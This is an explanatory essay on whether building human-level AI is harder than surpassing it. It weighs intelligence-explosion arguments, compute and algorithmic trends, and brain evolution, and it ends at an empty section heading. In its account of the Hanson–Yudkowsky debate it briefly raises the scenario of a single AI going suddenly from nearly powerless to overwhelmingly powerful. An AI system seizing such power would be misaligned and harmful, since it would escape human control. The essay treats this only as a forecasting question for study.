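# Is reaching human-level AI harder than going beyond it?

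## What the claim says and what "harder" can mean

Human-level AI means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that skilled people do. Many researchers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A superintelligence would be far better than the best people at nearly all of that work. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since the 1950s, and for almost as long some of them have argued that superintelligence would follow quickly. On this view, people may need many decades to build the first human-level system, but building stronger ones will then be comparatively easy.

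Whether this is right matters a lot for governments and companies. They will have to settle nearly everything about superintelligence beforehand if it comes months after human-level AI, but they can learn as they go if it comes a century after.

The claim is also ambiguous, because "harder" can mean that a step needs more work or that it takes longer. People who discuss AI often switch between these meanings, even though a step that needs more work can take less time.

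### Where the claim comes from

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) made an early version of the claim in terms of money. Good observed that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. So perhaps "our main problem", Good wrote, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could teach this machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

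The widely quoted version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Many people have since questioned that certainty, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, notes. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

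Both forecasts failed on the first half of the claim, which is about reaching human-level AI. Nobody built the machine, so nobody learned how fast its successors would arrive. If anything, the misses fit the idea that the first step is hard, and that a very able statistician underestimated it.

The 1965 argument also starts from a more advanced machine than people tend to remember, because Good's machine already far surpasses every human being. The argument gives a reason to expect that such a machine would lead to better ones, but leaves open how much work it would take to get from a system that merely matches people to one that far surpasses them. The 1962 paper does cover that step, but only with a bare estimate of a small percentage.

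In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) breaks the argument into three premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Each premise assumes that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities, as a nuclear war or a deliberate ban might. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers meant both figures to be cautious, but they allow more time for reaching human-level AI than for each step beyond it.

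Chalmers bases the middle premise on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If such a method produces the first human-level AI, AI+ follows more or less by definition, so the remaining question is whether the method will be extendible. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot refine the process to get geniuses. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron might also reach human level, but beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning seems extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer. When Chalmers wrote in 2010, it was not clear which method would succeed. The most capable systems now all come from machine learning, which makes the premise more plausible than it was then.

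The argument is weakest in its use of the word "easily". Engineers might be able to keep improving a learning system, but with each improvement requiring far more resources than the last. Most people would call that method extendible, but it would not provide the easy improvement Chalmers needs. Chalmers considers two other objections a sceptic could raise. Human beings might be at or near a peak of possible intelligence, or the limit of what human designers can create might happen to fall exactly at human level. He finds neither very plausible, and the second in particular would be an odd coincidence.

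The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers names this as the most promising place to attack. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in intelligence allows only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent in the one after, with the gain continuing to halve. Each machine would be better than the last, but the total improvement would only approach about 21 per cent, which is too little to call an explosion.

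In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two researchers who were themselves trying to build AGI, sharply separate the two halves of the claim. They set aside whether and when people can build a human-level system and consider only what happens after a well-qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". A system that could only serve as general household help would not count, because it could not improve the design of intelligent systems, and progress would still depend on how fast and how deeply humans can think. What they call the first real AGI has to understand its own design and compete with the best that human intellects can do.

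This separation is useful, but it means Loosemore and Goertzel count a great deal of the work as coming before the first real AGI. If that AGI must already be as good as the best human researchers, rapid progress after it is less surprising.

### Effort and elapsed time

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the claim its best-known modern form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the fourth chapter, he considers how long the takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence would take. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but didn't rule out a slow one.

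The reasoning runs through a short equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort people or machines apply to make a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for a given gain in intelligence. Bostrom applies the equation to every route to greater intelligence, including ones without computers. Organisations, for instance, have high recalcitrance. A vast number of people work to make them run better, yet the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year.

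If I is intelligence, O is optimisation power and R is recalcitrance, the equation is dI/dt = O/R. Rearranging it gives the time for a small gain, dt = (R/O) dI. Adding up R over all the small gains in a step gives the effort the step needs. Dividing that effort by the effort supplied per year gives the elapsed time, so effort and time can change independently.

A step can require more work and still take less time. Suppose, hypothetically, that reaching human-level AI requires 700,000 person-years of research. With 10,000 researchers working throughout, that takes 70 years. Suppose going from there to superintelligence requires ten times as much work, 7 million person-years, but AI systems can now do the research, and enough copies are running to equal 7 million human researchers. The second step then takes one year.

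The second step is therefore ten times harder but seventy times faster. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance has risen tenfold and optimisation power 700-fold. In this example, the second step is faster than the first if more than 100,000 researchers work on it. An easier step can also be slower. If the second step needed only 70,000 person-years, a tenth of the first, but government restrictions left only 500 researchers, it would take 140 years, twice as long as the first.

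The example is crude because it treats person-years as interchangeable, when a million researchers cannot always do in one year what one researcher could do in a million. Loosemore and Goertzel cite the old observation that nine women cannot produce a baby in one month, and grant that some crucial experiments may be similarly impossible to speed up. But this complication also concerns the relation between effort and time, so stating it properly still requires distinguishing the two.

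An older argument, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to Yudkowsky in 1996, depends on the same distinction. Assume that designers need two subjective years of work to double the speed of computers. If the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, they think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the second takes one calendar year, the third six months and the fourth three. Infinitely many doublings would then take four years in total. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out, and Yudkowsky later dropped the argument from hardware trends. The argument still illustrates the distinction, because each doubling takes as much work as the one before but half the calendar time.

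Bostrom argues that optimisation power will rise, first because a human-level system attracts money and talent, and later because the system does more and more of the work on itself. Bostrom calls the point where the system's own contribution becomes the larger share "crossover". He also argues that recalcitrance will probably hold steady or fall, partly because human-level AI might arrive with easy improvements still unused. Only this second claim implies that going further is *easier*, because rising optimisation power could make progress faster even if each gain took more effort than the last.

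Both parts have drawn objections. On the first, *Superintelligence 6* illustrates how weak the feedback can be when a tool does only a small part of the work. If Google made its search 10 per cent faster, and its staff spent half a per cent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 per cent of its work time and would make its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. A project would need something far broader than better search before it produced most of its own inputs. Optimisation power also rises in many fields when they become fashionable, without leading to explosive progress. The guide criticises the chapter for not estimating how much the effort would grow or where crossover lies.

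On the second part, Sebastian Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out what happens if recalcitrance does not stay put. Let the effort going into a system be αI + β, where αI is the system's contribution to its own improvement and β is the contribution of outsiders such as human researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

and intelligence grows exponentially. Now let recalcitrance rise with intelligence as well, because the system finds the obvious improvements first and has to search longer for the rest. If it rises in a straight line, the equation is

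dI/dt = (αI + β) / (γI + δ)

and as I becomes large the rate settles down to the constant α/γ. Every gain makes the system a better researcher and makes the next gain harder to find, and the two effects cancel. Growth is linear, and Benthall concludes that there would be no explosion.

That is correct about the shape of the curve, but it does not settle how long the change takes. If α/γ is large, a system could improve at a steady rate and still go from the level of an average person to well beyond the best one in a few months. Benthall also writes that Bostrom never mentions recalcitrance rising with intelligence. That seems too strong, because in the chapter Bostrom expects diminishing returns from several routes, including drugs, public health and eventually brain emulation. He finds recalcitrance hard to judge for AI algorithms.

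More fundamentally, Bostrom gives no units for any of the three terms, as Benthall also points out. *Superintelligence 6* calls the equation true by definition. It is a good way to organize the terms, but nobody can put numbers into it without first deciding what counts as a gain in intelligence and how large the gain is.

### Where the steps begin and end

Comparing the step from zero to human level with the step beyond it requires knowing where each step starts and ends, and all of these points are hard to define.

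"Zero" has no agreed date. Work could be counted from 1950, when Alan Turing published the paper asking whether machines can think, or from 2012, when neural networks trained on large data sets began to win at image recognition. The first choice gives 76 years of work so far and the second gives 14. Zero also has no agreed level of ability. By 1962, as Good reported, computers could already play draughts and prove elementary theorems, once with a neater proof than the programmers would have thought of. Nobody could build a machine with the intelligence of a lizard, but a lizard cannot play draughts, so it is unclear whether those computers were above or below a lizard's level.

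"Human level" is also defined in different ways. Chalmers sets it at the average person, while Loosemore and Goertzel set it at the best researchers. The human range is the span in a skill from an average person or a beginner to the best person alive. Chalmers's definition places this whole range in the second step, going beyond human level, and Loosemore and Goertzel's places it in the first, reaching human level. If the range is wide and hard to cross, the choice of definition could determine which step is harder.

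Definitions of "beyond human level" also vary. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, requires a superintelligence to be far cleverer than the most gifted people in nearly every area, and counts social skills and wisdom as well as scientific creativity. Loosemore and Goertzel mean between 100 and 1,000 times the human level, and they count speed towards it. At 1,000 times human speed, a machine might go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. Chalmers excludes speed and requires a difference in intelligence itself. If speed counts, a human-level system plus many faster chips may already be most of the way there, but under Chalmers's definition the chips alone would bring it no closer.

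AI's abilities are also uneven. Good wrote in 1965 that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy of calculation, while people had it in imagination. The details have changed, but AI systems are still far above people at some tasks and below them at others, so there may be no single day when a machine matches people overall. If "human-level" means matching people at everything, then by the time a machine catches up on its weakest skill, it will have long surpassed people at most others and will be close to superintelligent. In that case, the second step looks short because the definition counts much of the work as part of the first.

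Chalmers saw part of this problem and rebuilt the argument without the word "intelligence". His version needs only some capacity, perhaps programming, that improves the ability to create systems with more of that same capacity. Other abilities that people care about, such as doing science, will then rise to the extent that they are correlated with it, which has to be determined case by case. Chalmers doubts, for example, that happiness would rise as readily as scientific ability. A system well below human level overall could in principle start this process if it were good enough at designing AI.

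The lack of a scale for intelligence complicates all of this. Loosemore and Goertzel concede that no measure of general intelligence is precise, objective and usable much beyond the human range. IQ tests do not help, because an IQ score places a person relative to other people. Chalmers adds that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. Suppose four successive systems score 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on some test, and each took the same effort to build. On the raw scores, recalcitrance falls, because the effort per added point drops with each system. On a logarithmic scale, the same systems score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and recalcitrance stays constant.

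Without such a scale, we can still compare the effort and time it takes to get from one ability to another if both are specified in advance, for example from a system that does the work of an average programmer to one that outdoes the best. Questions of this kind have answers, but there may be no answer to whether intelligence as such gets harder to increase.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, asks a more basic question, which is why human level should be a special threshold at all. Human intelligence is one point on what may be a very long spectrum, and people have often wrongly placed themselves at the centre of things in the history of science. Nothing in the mathematics of learning algorithms is known to change when a machine passes human level.

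The best available reply, implicit in Loosemore and Goertzel, is that human level matters because humans currently do the research. Once machines can do it, the supply of researchers no longer depends on how many people there are or how long they take to train. This is a real reason to expect a change at human level, but the change is in optimisation power, and it doesn't imply that the problems themselves become easier. The argument also makes the threshold less sharp, since machines can take over some parts of AI research long before others.

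The claim therefore divides into several questions, and a person could sensibly accept it on some and reject it on others. Was early progress slow because the problem was so hard, or because researchers had so little computing power? Does the evolution of the human brain suggest that the last stretch before human intelligence was short? How wide is the human range, and how long have machines taken to cross it in particular skills? Could most of the work be finished before a system looks impressive, because one missing piece still limits its performance? How does the pace of progress change when AI systems do AI research, and what might still hold them back? The last two questions are about evidence. What have researchers measured so far as AI takes over parts of that work, and how long do experts expect the step from human level to beyond it to take?

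## Why the first seventy years of AI were slow

AI research began in the 1950s, and machines took about seventy years to come near human ability. People cite this most often as evidence that reaching human level is the hard part, but the time taken doesn't show how much effort was needed. Progress may have been slow because researchers were waiting for faster computers, because the field had too few people and too little funding, or because the ideas were hard to find. These explanations lead to quite different expectations about going beyond human level.

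### Waiting for faster computers

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, attributed AI's slow progress to hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he estimated how much computing power it would take to match the brain. He started with the retina because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in a video image. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to match it. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS.

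From 1960 to 1990, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 million instructions per second (MIPS). AI groups used the gains to buy cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones. In the 1950s, the few AI centres had some of the largest computers in the world. Many groups were buying $100,000 machines by the early 1980s, $10,000 machines by the middle of the decade, and $1,000 personal computers in 1990, all with about 1 MIPS. Funding had fallen, more groups were sharing it, and according to Moravec, some researchers still felt that the early machines should have been powerful enough. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print and recognise speech reasonably well.

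Chess is the closest thing to a control group, because companies such as IBM kept lending chess programmers their best machines. Chess programs improved steadily for forty years, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves the machines could explore. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so faster computers improve chess play more directly than they would improve translation, for example.

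Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is uncertain. He scaled up from the retina by size, but by his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count would put the brain at only 1,000 times the retina's computing power, or 1 million MIPS, which the best supercomputers of 1998 already exceeded. Even so, a 1-MIPS machine fell short of either estimate by a factor of at least a million.

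Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs and lost to general methods that used more computation. In chess, deep search beat programs based on human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers spent years designing ways to find edges and shapes by hand, which neural networks later replaced.

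If Sutton is right, much of the work done in those seventy years contributed little to the systems that eventually succeeded, so counting it all would overstate how much work the step required. Leaving out the failed approaches entirely would go a bit too far, because finding out which approaches fail is part of research. Still, researchers couldn't show that a method worked at large scale until they had computers powerful enough to run it.

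Moravec's figures are roughly consistent with modern ones. A 500-MIPS computer running for the whole of 1998 would have carried out about 1.6 × 10^16 instructions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. It also finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same rate. Working backwards from Grok 4 at that rate puts the largest runs of 2020 at about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. This means the amount of computation doubled about once a year on average between 1998 and 2020, although instructions and operations are not quite the same unit.

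| Period | Computing power for one AI project | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1990 | about 1 MIPS | almost none |
| 1990–1998 | from 1 to 500 MIPS | about twofold |
| 1998–2020 | from about 10^16 to 10^23 operations in all | about twofold (rough estimate) |
| 2020–2025 | from about 10^23 to 5 × 10^26 operations in all | about fivefold |

A brain running at 100 million MIPS for thirty years would perform about 10^23 operations. Training runs first reached that total around 2020, at about the same time as language models with a wide range of abilities arrived, which fits the hardware explanation well. But the models of 2020 were far from human level, and later ones had better algorithms as well as up to a few thousand times as much computation, so matching a brain's computation was not sufficient by itself.

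To the extent that AI was slow because it lacked hardware, the delay is weak evidence of how hard the ideas were and no reason to expect the next wait to be as long. General computing took thirty years, from 1960 to 1990, to grow 100,000-fold. At fivefold growth a year, the same increase takes about seven years.

### Few people and little money

Nobody seems to have kept a running count of AI researchers, but two surveys give an idea of the scale. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe that poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. For their own poll in 2012 and 2013, they contacted a Greek professional association that admits only published AI researchers and had about 250 members.

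Suppose there were 300 AI researchers worldwide in 1972. If their number had grown by 5 per cent a year, there would have been about 2,200 by 2013, and more than a tenth of them would have belonged to the Greek association, which is hard to believe. Growth of 10 per cent a year is more plausible, and gives about 15,000 researchers in 2013 and 50,000 today. At that rate, about 60 per cent of all person-years of AI research fall in the last ten years, compared with about 40 per cent if growth were 5 per cent.

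Recent spending figures are much better than the old ones. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. Some of this money pays for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for users, so about 60 per cent went on research and training.

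If the world spent $1 billion a year on AI research from 1956 to 2016, in today's money, the total was $60 billion. That is probably generous for much of the period. If OpenAI devotes 60 per cent of its computing budget to research, it will have spent about $40 billion on research in 2025 and 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the large cloud companies' expected AI investment at nearly $700 billion for 2026. If even a tenth of that supports research, it will exceed the total for those first sixty years. A cautious guess is that the last ten years account for three-quarters of all the money ever spent on AI research.

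The use of computing power is even more concentrated in recent years. If it grows fivefold every year, the latest year accounts for four-fifths of all the computing power ever used. Even if it only doubled every year, the last ten years would account for 99.9 per cent.

So the seventy years contain much less work than they appear to, and most of it is recent. This makes the long delay weaker evidence that the problem is hard, but it does not show that the problem is easy, since the last stretch used an enormous amount of money and computing power. It mainly changes the expected timing. If the number of researchers has grown by 10 per cent a year, today's researchers could repeat all the person-years of work since the 1950s in about ten years without hiring anyone. A next step that needed as much work as the first would then take about a seventh of the time. This estimate leaves out any research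 AI systems do themselves, which is the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Whether the ideas came late

If ideas were the main obstacle, we should find cases where computers were powerful enough but researchers still lacked the method. Modern systems depend on a fairly short list of advances. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple neural network that learns from examples, and Arthur Samuel at IBM wrote a draughts program that learned how to score positions. Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each connection in a many-layered network, became widely known in 1986. Convolutional networks, which look for the same pattern everywhere in an image, also date from the 1980s. Around 2010 researchers began training networks on graphics chips, and in 2017 Google researchers introduced the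 transformer, the design behind today's language models. Later advances were training on huge amounts of internet text, reinforcement learning from human ratings and, in late 2024, reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering.

Backpropagation is the best candidate for an idea that came late. It needs only calculus that mathematicians had known for centuries, and several people worked out versions of it before 1986. Someone could probably have popularised it twenty years earlier, but the likely result is only a few small demonstrations, because computers were too slow. The largest training runs of 2020 used about five billion times as many operations as a 1-MIPS computer could perform in a year. Walsh quotes Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, making the same point about speech recognition. LeCun said earlier neural networks failed to break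 records because "they were not big enough".

The transformer's mathematics is mostly multiplication of large tables of numbers, and someone could have written it down in the 1990s, but they might not have noticed that it was good. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many algorithmic improvements give little or no benefit in small training runs and a large benefit in big ones. He illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each input. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A researcher who tested such an idea on a small computer would see almost no benefit and move on.

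Moravec saw something similar in programs that read printed text. At 10 MIPS, the good ones used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs that learned from examples replaced them, because the programs by then had too many settings for people to adjust manually.

Reasoning models may be an exception. Language models good enough to benefit from the training behind them probably existed in 2023, so the idea may have been a year or two late, which is a short delay by the standards of the field.

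The ideas may still have been hard to find. While computers were too slow, researchers had decades to find and refine methods they could not yet use properly. If fast computers had arrived in 1970, the missing ideas might well have become the obstacle. Because the hardware was slow, we can't easily tell how long the ideas alone would have taken. This matters because research beyond human level may not have a stock of old ideas to draw on.

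### Early successes and failed predictions

The field's first years suggest the opposite, that the problem got harder as people worked on it. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Müller and Bostrom recount that researchers were soon promising human-level AI within a few decades. They had some reason for confidence. Samuel's program beat a Connecticut draughts champion, other programs proved theorems, and the US government paid for a large project to translate Russian scientific papers. By 1960 the results in reasoning and translation were already disappointing, and by 1970 the field looked even less promising.

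Researchers did not stay optimistic for long. When Michie asked how many years it would take to reach adult human intelligence, only 1 per cent chose ten years and 17 per cent chose twenty, while 44 per cent chose fifty or more, a forecast that has held up fairly well. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since Dartmouth, the organisers asked when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 per cent said in more than fifty years and another 41 per cent said never. That already looks too pessimistic, although "every aspect" is a demanding standard. Experts have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic, so the failed promises of the 1950s are weak evidence that AI is always harder than researchers think.

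Walsh explains the early optimism by diminishing returns. AI projects often make many easy gains at first and then are very hard to improve further, so anyone who extrapolates from the first few years will expect too much. If that pattern holds, gains beyond human level should be harder than those before it.

Moravec's account of the same history leads to a different conclusion. He imagines human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computing power is a flood rising through it. People find the skills on the peaks easy because they were important for survival for so long, and find arithmetic hard even though it takes very little computation. On this view, the pioneers solved problems that people find hard but that take little computation,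 and wrongly concluded that the rest would take even less.

The two accounts are compatible, but only Walsh's gives a reason to expect trouble beyond human level. Moravec's account suggests that the hard part is matching what people do without thinking, and that a machine that could do this would be far ahead of people at much else. The speech and vision results favour Moravec's account, since both fields advanced a great deal when the networks and data sets grew. They do not rule out Walsh's pattern, because each gain took much more computing power than the one before.

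### How much comes from algorithms

Older comparisons of better algorithms with more computing power gave algorithms a substantial share of the credit for progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Katja Grace's 2013 study of chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields, which found that gains from algorithms over several decades were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. Grace thought these figures were somewhat optimistic, because people tend to measure the problems that are going well. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), better algorithms across computing have often had the same effect as doubling the available computing power every one to two years.

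For recent AI models the rate is much higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then used a simple equation:

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, an average of 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so a year of better algorithms raised capability about as much as using six times the computing power.

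The uncertainty is very large. The central estimate ranges from fourfold to twentyfold a year, depending on which of Meta's model families k is taken from, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, which Davidson's point about scale puts in doubt.

Taken at face value, the central estimate attributes nearly equal shares of progress to algorithms and computing power. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and algorithms account for about 0.3 of that. The rest is close to what fivefold annual growth in computing power would produce under the same equation. Together, the two multiplied effective compute, meaning computing power times the efficiency of the algorithms, about thirtyfold a year.

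Better chips now explain rather little of the growth in computation used to train AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computation per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. For training computation to grow fivefold a year, companies have to increase their spending on it nearly fourfold a year. The wait for cheaper hardware may explain much of the delay before 2012, but recent progress has come mostly from better algorithms and bigger budgets.

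Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms a still larger role, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than a fifth of what Grok 4 took in 2025. Kaplan also compares the earlier Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), so the improvement came mainly from later training.

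Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), on the other hand, credits growth in computing power with much of AI's progress so far. The two accounts differ partly because Kaplan is describing the last few years at leading companies, and partly because the effects of computing power and better algorithms are hard to separate. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, often large ones, so a model that takes little computation to train may have taken a lot to develop. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

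## What the evolution of the human brain suggests

The history of AI covers only the approach to human level. For evidence about what comes next, many people look to evolution, the one process that has already produced human-level intelligence. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animals with brains to something like a chimpanzee. It then took only a few million years to produce people who farm and do physics, and the general plan of the brain changed very little. If the steps get shorter as intelligence rises, it would be odd for engineers to reach human level and then make only slow progress beyond it.

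### The evolutionary timetable

Most of the dates below come from *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012). The rest come from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky takes several of those from the economist Robin Hanson.

| Event | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Earth forms | 4.54 billion |
| First animal brains | about 600 million |
| Last common ancestor of humans and octopuses | at least 560 million |
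| Last common ancestor of humans and crows | about 300 million |
| Last common ancestor of humans and elephants | about 100 million |
| Last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees | about 6 million |
| *Homo erectus* | about 1.8 million |
| Farming | about 10,000 |
| Industry | about 200 |

So by the time the human and chimpanzee lines split, 99 per cent of the history of brains was already over.

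The human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's according to the philosopher Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), and four times according to Yudkowsky. Typical volumes of about 1,350 and 400 cubic centimetres give a ratio of about 3.4. Humans have a larger prefrontal cortex and no doubt many small changes, but no major new organ. This similarity is less certain than it sounds because, according to an article published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, researchers traditionally compared human and ape brains only by size and surface features and largely ignored their internal organisation.

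A popular version of the argument also covers differences between people. On its scale, rats score 30, chimpanzees 60, the average person 98 and Einstein 100. An AI that gained two points a year would take fifteen years to get from rat to chimpanzee, but only one year to get from the average person to Einstein. The average person and Einstein are so close because their brains share the same design and differ only by the ordinary variation between people. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the mathematician John von Neumann, who far outdid his contemporaries although his brain was less than twice the average size.

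But this conclusion depends entirely on the gaps between the scores, and the scores reflect how similar the brains are and how long evolution took. Neither measures how much work an engineer would need to do. People like Einstein are also so rare that it takes a very large population to produce one. On other measures, such as ratings in games, the gap between an average person and the best looks much wider.

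### Whether evolution met diminishing returns

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. They disagreed mainly about how likely a single AI was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky above 10 per cent.

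In that debate, Yudkowsky thought the gap between people and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a threshold at which a few last changes turn a passable mind into a far more powerful one. But he added that six million years leaves time for many separate adaptations, and that this may not apply at all to machines built by programmers.

Yudkowsky was more confident about hardware. Many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. If intelligence worked that way, people would need brains hundreds of times larger than an ape's. Human brains are only a few times larger, with whatever design improvements evolution found. An AI could add hardware much faster than evolution enlarged the brain. He contrasted a fivefold increase in brain size over five million years with an AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

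By 2013 Yudkowsky had developed this into an argument about diminishing returns. *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. By Yudkowsky's dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If each gain were ten times as hard as the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. Yudkowsky concedes that the species are arbitrary markers, so he also looks for other evidence.

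The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If mutations let a smaller brain do the same thinking, and more thinking were of little use, brains should have shrunk, leaving more energy for the rest of the body. But brains grew, so better designs must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Similarly, people who get more efficient light bulbs sometimes use so much more light that their bills go up.

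The evolution of the human brain is good evidence against steeply diminishing returns on the way to human level. It is weaker evidence about progress beyond it, because brains seem to have stopped growing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, and Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong pressure for larger brains in recent evolution. Perhaps larger heads made childbirth too dangerous, cleverer people did not have more children, or extra tissue no longer added much intelligence. Only the last explanation would suggest that AI will also struggle to go beyond human level.

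Using the dates at all is also a problem, because they measure elapsed time and the argument is about effort. Once our ancestors were competing mainly with their brains, selection on brains was probably much stronger than before. The last step could have been short because far more evolutionary effort went into it.

Yudkowsky replies with a result from population genetics. If a mutation raises its bearer's reproductive success by a fraction s, it has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of N individuals, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with an advantage of 3 per cent has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. With an advantage of 0.3 per cent, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans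 from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller benefit than the last, brain evolution would have slowed almost to a stop.

However, the formula measures benefits in surviving offspring, which need not rise in proportion to intelligence. Yudkowsky grants that if everyone wanted the cleverest mate, a tiny gain in intelligence could bring a large gain in offspring. So his argument makes steeply diminishing returns unlikely but can't rule them out.

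### Brains or culture

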